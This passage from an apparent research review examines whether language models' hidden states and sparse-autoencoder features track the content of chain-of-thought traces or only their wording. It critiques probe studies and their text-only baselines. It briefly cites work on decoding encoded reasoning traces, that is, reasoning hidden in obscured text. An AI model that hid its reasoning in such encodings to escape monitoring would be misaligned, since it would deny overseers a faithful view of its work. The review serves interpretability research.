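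These irrelevant traces kept the format of a search but contained no useful information about the maze being solved. A model that learned to write them had to find the path from the maze's description alone. The extra tokens may have given it more computation, or the regular format may have made training easier. In either case, internal features that tracked the content of the trace would not have helped it solve the maze.

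The same may not hold for DeepSeek-R1 or its students. The maze traces have no hedges or planning phrases, and the maze models learned a single task. In the ticket problem, a later step adds 24 and 18 because earlier steps produced those numbers, and a trace for a different ticket problem would not supply them. Stechly and colleagues chose mazes because nobody can check the long, ambiguous traces of large models in the same way. Their result still shows that a model that benefits from writing a trace does not necessarily use what the trace means.

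### When a student learns the manner but not the judgement

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) also finds that students can pick up the form of reasoning without its substance. It compared the length of models' traces with the time people took over the same problems. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.64 for the teachers, which wrote more on problems that took people longer. It was significantly weaker for the distilled students, which had learned to write at length but not when length was useful. This is a reason for particular caution about the distilled Llama model, since features that track only style may be more common in a model trained by imitation than in one rewarded for correct answers.

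Training on solutions in an unsuitable style can also harm a model. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that small models often learned less from a stronger model's polished solutions than from their own, even where the stronger model's logic was better. It attributes this to the small models' greater difficulty learning the stronger model's style. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that imitating another model makes a student model reason in a way it handles badly. For instance, after training on outputs from a Llama model, Qwen models stopped setting out their mathematics in their usual format. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes restyling a model's traces to make them less useful to imitators. One of its styles uses dense jargon. In another, the model states a wrong answer and retracts it before solving the problem,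 which also changes the content.

If the style of a trace affects how well a model solves problems, a feature that tracks style may also affect the model's performance. For instance, it may keep the model to a format in which it calculates reliably.

Researchers could combine the two kinds of comparison by looking for features in student models trained on altered traces, starting with those that Li and colleagues trained without reasoning keywords. If features resembling the 46 also emerged in these students, and were active where the students corrected themselves, cue words in the training traces could not have produced those features.

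## Hidden-state studies that control for wording

None of the 248 features that Ma and colleagues examined passed their tests, but they tested features one at a time, using a dictionary that discards part of every activation. A probe avoids both limits because it reads the whole hidden state and can combine thousands of numbers that mean little separately. But a probe can also learn wording or format instead of content, so its accuracy is informative only alongside controls for what can be predicted from the text alone.

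### Eight operations in the hidden states

Seogyeong Jeong and colleagues ran the most extensive set of such controls in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They asked whether hidden states distinguish the operations that a trace performs, such as recalling a formula or working out a sum. They collected correct solutions to mathematical and theorem-based problems from three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 divide each trace into spans and label them. The main analysis covers eight operations, illustrated here with the ticket problem:

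| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extraction | "A ticket costs 12 euros." |
| Direct mapping | "Children pay half, so c = a / 2." |
| Decomposition | "Work out the adults first, then the children." |
| Recall | "To halve a number, divide it by 2." |
| Deduction | "All three are under age, so all three pay the child fare." |
| Algebraic manipulation | "2a + 3(a / 2) = 3.5a" |
| Arithmetic computation | "3 × 6 = 18" |
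| Final answer | "The total is 42 euros." |

The probe works in five steps:

1. Record the model's hidden states at one layer. Represent each span by its middle token or by the average over its tokens, using a window of 50 tokens for longer spans.
2. Scale each representation to length 1 and keep the 128 directions along which the training spans vary most.
3. Apply linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of those directions that best separate the labelled groups. Eight groups need at most seven combinations.
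4. For each operation $c$, draw a direction from the average of all other spans to the average of the spans with that label:

$$d_c = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}}{\|\mu_c - \mu_{\neg c}\|}$$

5. Score each new span $z$ by $z \cdot d_c$, and calculate the AUROC for telling spans of operation $c$ from all the others.

The researchers fitted everything on up to 300 training spans per operation and tested on up to 60 others. For Qwen3-8B, 14 of the 608 questions appeared in both sets, which is too few to explain the results. Leaving out the supervised projection (step 3) barely changed this model's score (0.938 instead of 0.937), so the projection did not create the separation.

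The sample leans towards short, tidy traces because the researchers capped each answer at 4,096 tokens, well below Qwen3-8B's average length in thinking mode on competition problems, and kept only correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model with no training in long chains of thought.

### How far word counts and position go

Two simpler classifiers show how much of the result requires hidden states. One uses only a span's position in the trace, and the other uses only its word counts, either raw or weighted toward rare words. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight operations, using the better of the two word-count methods.

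| Model | Position only | Word counts | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The hidden states do better in every model, but word counts alone account for much of the separation. Word counts get four fifths of the way from chance (0.5) to the hidden-state score for Qwen3-8B, and about nine tenths of the way for Qwen2.5-7B. Decomposition is especially easy to recognise from its stock phrases, and word counts do slightly better than hidden states on it by a second measure that puts more weight on precision.

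The comparison also favors the hidden states, because a word count ignores order and covers only the span itself. "x is greater than y" and "y is greater than x" produce the same counts. The hidden states at the span's tokens also reflect the question and the whole trace up to that point. "So it is 42" might be a sum or a final answer depending on what came before, and only the hidden states contain that information. A fairer baseline would be a separate language model given the same span and preceding context.

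Such a rival might well close the gap, because GPT-5 assigned every label by reading the text. A good enough reader could therefore find in the text anything the hidden states contain about the labels. The result shows that the model represents more than the words in a span, but it doesn't show that the model represents information missing from the text.

GPT-5's labels are imperfect too. Seven people, including three of the paper's authors, labelled 84 spans, with three people labelling each span. GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 spans (76%), compared with 12.5% expected from random guessing. If some of its errors come from wording, such as labelling any sentence with "therefore" as a deduction, a probe trained on its labels will learn to make the same errors.

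### Harder tests of the operation probe

Jeong and colleagues also tested the probe on spans where vocabulary should mislead it. From the training spans, they listed the 5% of words most characteristic of each operation, then selected test spans that contained words from another operation's list. The probe still reached 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B on these spans. A detector that relied on a few cue words would have done much worse if the spans contained only misleading cues. But the spans can also contain words characteristic of their own operation, and they report no word-count score for this subset, so it is unclear how misleading the words were.

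The study's matched comparison is closer to the two cells missing from the usual contrast set. It pairs each span with one that has similar words but a different operation, and another that has different words but the same operation. For all eight operations, the span with the same operation had the closer probe score in the median case. The confidence interval excluded zero for five of them, but not for recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic, so the evidence is weakest for the operations that do the calculating.

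Arithmetic spans are full of digits, which could explain the arithmetic result. Among spans in which digits and mathematical symbols made up 50% to 75% of the tokens, the AUROC for arithmetic was 0.816, lower than for any of the other four operations in that subset. Only ten of the 49 spans were arithmetic, so this is a rough estimate.

Another check follows common words such as "of", "so" and "the" through the layers. In Qwen3-8B, the hidden states of these words are mixed across operations in the early layers and separate by operation in the middle ones. The probe's signal is also spread more evenly over a span in the middle layers, whereas in the early layers it is concentrated on a few tokens. Both findings rule out a probe that works like a list of single words, but not one that relies on nearby vocabulary, because by the middle layers the hidden state at "the" contains information about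 the words before it.

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) changes the surface text much more drastically. It finds that a probe built from a plain name, such as "Sally Ride", still responds most strongly where an encoded trace discusses that person. This shows that the model tracks the topic of a passage, but not that it tracks the operation the passage performs.

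### Masked context and wrong steps

To find out where the signal comes from, the researchers kept the text of a trace fixed and prevented the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it. The span's score for its own operation fell by 0.44 on average, with significant drops for five of the eight operations. The model therefore uses earlier text to form this representation. This drop would be expected if the model follows the argument, but it would also occur if the previous sentence had announced the next step, as in "Now let's add these up".

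For comparison, they ran the same pipeline on *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, using GPT-5 to label passages as questions, responses, assertions, speculation or information. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.551 across layers, compared with 0.936 for the reasoning operations, and masking the context did not lower its scores overall. The method evidently doesn't find strong structure for every set of labels. However, a sum and a plan differ more in vocabulary and notation than two lines of a novel do, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning without a word-count score for the novel.

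The test on mistakes is the most informative about what the probe tracks. The researchers took Qwen3-8B traces that ended in wrong answers and separated spans with an explicit error from spans without one. The probe, trained only on correct traces, could still identify the operation in a faulty span, such as arithmetic in "10 − 3 = 6". Its AUROC was 0.955 in the faulty spans and 0.971 in the others.

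The hidden states are thus sensitive to one part of the content, the kind of operation in a step, but hardly to another, whether the result follows. A reader who labels the steps of somebody else's proof shows the same pattern. The hidden states could support that kind of reading even if the model reached its answer in some other way. To test this, researchers could give a model a trace that another model wrote for a problem the first model cannot solve. If the probe worked equally well there, it would be measuring comprehension of the text rather than the computation behind an answer, though comprehension is still more than a response to style.

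### A feature that pseudo-reasoning did not activate

One sparse-autoencoder feature has passed a different kind of wording control. Zhenghao He and colleagues identified it in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* by comparing two prompts for the same 1,000 school maths problems. One prompt asked for the answer "directly without explanations" and the other asked for step-by-step work. They ranked features by how much their strength differed between the prompts at the first token the model generates, and kept those that raised accuracy when amplified. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they selected feature 8629 at layer 19.

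The feature responded to several prompts that encourage careful work without asking for steps, including "Think carefully before answering" and "Explain how you get the answer". The researchers also wrote a pseudo-reasoning prompt that instructed the model to restate the problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore", do no calculation, and then give the answer. The feature was even less active under this prompt than under the request for a direct answer.

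A feature for those three words should have responded if the researchers measured it after the model had written them. But they had selected the feature at the first generated token, when the model had only read the instructions. If they also measured it there, the experiment shows that the feature responds differently to prompts that ask the model to work something out and prompts that ask it not to. Those prompts also differ in wording, so the feature could be responding to that instead.

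The feature also responds weakly to the type of prompt. On 200 problems per condition, its highest strength in the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 with the direct one, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.13. That gives a Cohen's d of about 0.3, the minimum that Ma and colleagues required of a candidate feature. The correlation between the feature and the type of prompt was 0.14. The feature's strength had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct.

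Steering had a much larger effect. The researchers amplified the feature at the first generated token only:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.5% | 17 |
| Direct answer, random feature amplified | 26.1% | 29 |
| Direct answer, feature 8629 amplified | 73.3% | 83 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 79.3% | 234 |

The random-feature control shows that an arbitrary disturbance does not produce this gain, but the steered model no longer answers directly. In the paper's example, the most likely first tokens without steering are answers or symbols such as "16" and "$". With steering, the most likely first token is "Let", a common way to begin a worked solution. A model that has written "Let" will probably continue with steps, and the steps improve the answer. Amplifying the feature even slightly later had far less effect, which fits this explanation.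 The paper does not report the obvious control of starting the unsteered model's answer with "Let".

The method also raised the accuracy of a reasoning-trained model, the distilled Llama model, from 36.8% to 74.8% on the same benchmark. With its usual chain of thought, the model scored 77.4%.

A suppression experiment suggests that features can affect more than the opening word. In Qwen3-4B, the researchers removed the contribution of 25 features throughout the prompt and the answer. Accuracy with the step-by-step prompt fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the answers became slightly longer, so the model did not need these features to write at length. However, the paper does not report suppressing 25 other features of similar strength, so the drop in accuracy could reflect general damage. The 25 features also come from a different model than feature 8629.

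Nobody appears to have tested feature 8629 with paraphrases, and it would probably fail Ma and colleagues' test. The feature is active mainly at the start of an answer and fades quickly, so it is inactive during most of the reasoning whatever the wording. Its discoverers describe it as an indicator that the model has entered a reasoning mode. A more suitable test would ask the model to solve problems using only equations, with no introductory phrase, and check whether the feature is active at the first token. If it were still active when the next token was "2" instead of "Let", it would represent something closer to a decision to work the problem out.

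### Probes for right and wrong answers

Correctness is a better target than operation labels for testing whether hidden states carry more information than the text shows. A reader can identify an operation label from the text, but often cannot tell whether an answer is right without solving the problem.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested five distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B. They split each trace into chunks that contained an intermediate answer, had Google's Gemini judge whether each answer was correct, and trained a small probe to predict this from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the chunk. For the distilled Llama model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on the MATH benchmark. Its probabilities were well calibrated, differing on MATH from the actual share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points on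 average. Stopping the model once the probability reached 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%.

A probe on the model's hidden states partway through a chunk also predicted whether the coming answer would be right. Its predictions improved mainly in the first and last tenths of the chunk. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not trained on long traces, did much worse. But that model read its own short solutions, so the two models differed in the text they read as well as in their training.

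Zhang and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and wording could contribute to their probe's accuracy in several ways. They found chunk boundaries by searching for "wait", "alternatively" and similar expressions. The last layer's state also determines the next token, so at the end of a chunk it reflects whether the model is about to write "Wait" or to finish, and models presumably finish more often after correct answers. The probe transferred well between the two sets of maths problems but poorly to logic puzzles, where a probe trained on GSM8K reached only 0.56. A probe that detected correctness in general should have transferred better to the puzzles.

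Question difficulty is another possible explanation. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a probe predicted success on trivia questions from the hidden state right after the question, before the model began its answer. Such a probe can only estimate how likely the model is to succeed on that kind of question, since there is no reasoning yet to assess. The signal was weaker for mathematics in the earlier work, but it may still contribute to the results of any probe that compares answers to different questions.

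Later studies added text baselines. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, predicted from the first step of a solution whether the final answer would be wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times, and examined answers that had not stated a result after 48 tokens. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used complete traces from Qwen3 in thinking mode. Their text baseline combined eleven properties of the trace, including its number of sentences and how often checking or backtracking sentences appeared.

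| Study | Model and stage | Text only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, after the first step | 0.590 | 0.787 |
| *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* | Looped model, before any stated answer | 0.515 | 0.758 |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, complete trace | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, complete trace | 0.77 | 0.81 |

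The large gaps come from short passages and simple text classifiers. Over a complete trace, eleven surface properties of the text predict correctness almost as well as the hidden states do. Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that they would credit a probe with using hidden information only if it beat the surface properties by 0.05. The difference was smaller than that at both sizes, but it was above zero, and adding the probe's score to the surface properties improved the prediction.

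Yuan and colleagues' text classifier is weak for the same reason as the operations classifier. It counts words in the first step, while the hidden state has also processed the question. The study of the looped model reports that the model's hidden states do not outperform every method that reads the visible text in comparisons across different questions.

Comparing several attempts at the same question holds difficulty constant. Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and analyzed the problems that had both right and wrong attempts. The probe gave wrong attempts higher error scores in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B (Cohen's d from 0.55 to 0.69). The study of the looped model also found a signal that distinguishes two answers to the same question. These results are the best evidence in this group that hidden states reflect how a particular attempt is going,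 although two attempts at one problem can still differ in wording.

The same control failed in the only reasoning-trained model that Yuan and colleagues tested, a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The difference had the wrong sign (d = −0.30) and was not significant. The researchers attribute this to having only 14 problems with mixed outcomes, which is plausible. The model's overall AUROC of 0.852 may mostly reflect which questions are hard, and repeating the test with more problems would help check this.

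If a model tracked the content of its trace closely, its hidden states should also show where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues looked for the fatal step in each failed trace, which might be a sign error. They cut a trace at many points, let the model continue several times from each, and found the step after which it almost never reached the right answer. None of their individual probes located this step more accurately than a rule that uses only the length of the trace and guesses a late step. The one positive sign was that, in the 8B model, predicted correctness was lower at the fatal step than at other steps in similar positions. They detected no such difference in the 4B model, for which they had about a tenth as many traces.

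### Why no single feature may track what a probe can read

The operation probe uses one direction per operation, which is compatible with the failure of single features in Ma and colleagues' tests. A probe can use any direction in activation space, while a feature must be one of the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary. The probe's direction may be a mixture of many dictionary features, none of which tracks the operation alone.

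For example, suppose the dictionary has no feature for arithmetic in general but has 50 features for particular kinds, such as prices or fractions. Each has strength 1 on a different 2% of arithmetic spans and 0 everywhere else. Cohen's d for each feature is then only 0.2, and its AUROC is 0.51, barely above chance, so none would become a candidate under Ma and colleagues' selection rule. Yet the 50 strengths sum to 1 on every arithmetic span and 0 on all others, so a probe that adds them up classifies every span correctly.

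Many weak signals can have the same effect. Suppose an operation raises each of $n$ features slightly, by 0.2 standard deviations, and the features otherwise vary independently. Adding them makes the difference $n$ times as large but the random variation only $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, so the combined effect is

$$d_{\text{total}} = 0.2\sqrt{n}$$

| Features combined | Cohen's d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
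| 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.92 |

A hundred features, each nearly useless alone, would together come close to the 0.937 that Jeong and colleagues measured. Real features are correlated, so it would usually take more. A sparse autoencoder may also set such small signals to zero, as Ma and colleagues' theorem predicts for patterns spread over many directions. A probe can therefore succeed where single features fail, but this is equally true whether it detects content or style, so wording controls are still needed to tell which.

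Subhnil and colleagues provide some direct evidence that sparse features are more informative together. They used transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce the output of one component of a layer. A classifier using transcoder features from six layers separated problems the model could not solve from problems where a single step had ruined the attempt. For the 8B model, it beat the best text baseline by 0.055, which met the researchers' margin, and also beat the same classifier using ordinary hidden states. But the transcoder input is 40 to 64 times as wide as the hidden-state input, and the researchers did not test a random input of the same width.

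Some content may not have a direction that is shared between problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied the hidden state of a single token in a trace into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately. The copied state often produced the correct answer, sometimes even when the original trace had ended in a wrong one. A state that recorded only a hesitant tone could hardly supply a correct answer, although the receiving run also has the question as input and may compute part of the answer itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares states that succeed in such transfers with states that fail, and computes a separate direction for each question. If those directions differ widely between questions, an autoencoder has no recurring pattern to learn, and averaging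 over many traces would cancel them out.

Researchers can also work with groups of features instead of single ones. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang and Lei, 2026) derives one vector each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and ties each vector to the space spanned by a set of relevant dictionary features. Steering with the deductive vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on deduction problems from 49.0% to 56.5%. The three original vectors were nearly perpendicular, which Wang and Lei interpret as evidence that the model represents the three kinds of reasoning separately. But the problems for each kind came from a different dataset, as in Sahoo and colleagues' study, so the vectors may partly represent the datasets' formats. The method also contrasts prompts that help the model with prompts that mislead it, and does not control for differences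 in their wording.

A direct test would be to train the operation probe on a sparse autoencoder's feature strengths, using the single best feature, then ten, then a hundred, then all of them. A final probe would be trained on the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Testing each probe on spans rewritten in several styles would show whether the larger groups of features track the operation or only a wider range of phrases.

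None of the studies in this section tested a large production model. The largest model tested was Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model with no training in long chains of thought. Probes need access to hidden states, so outside researchers cannot run these experiments on models whose weights are private.
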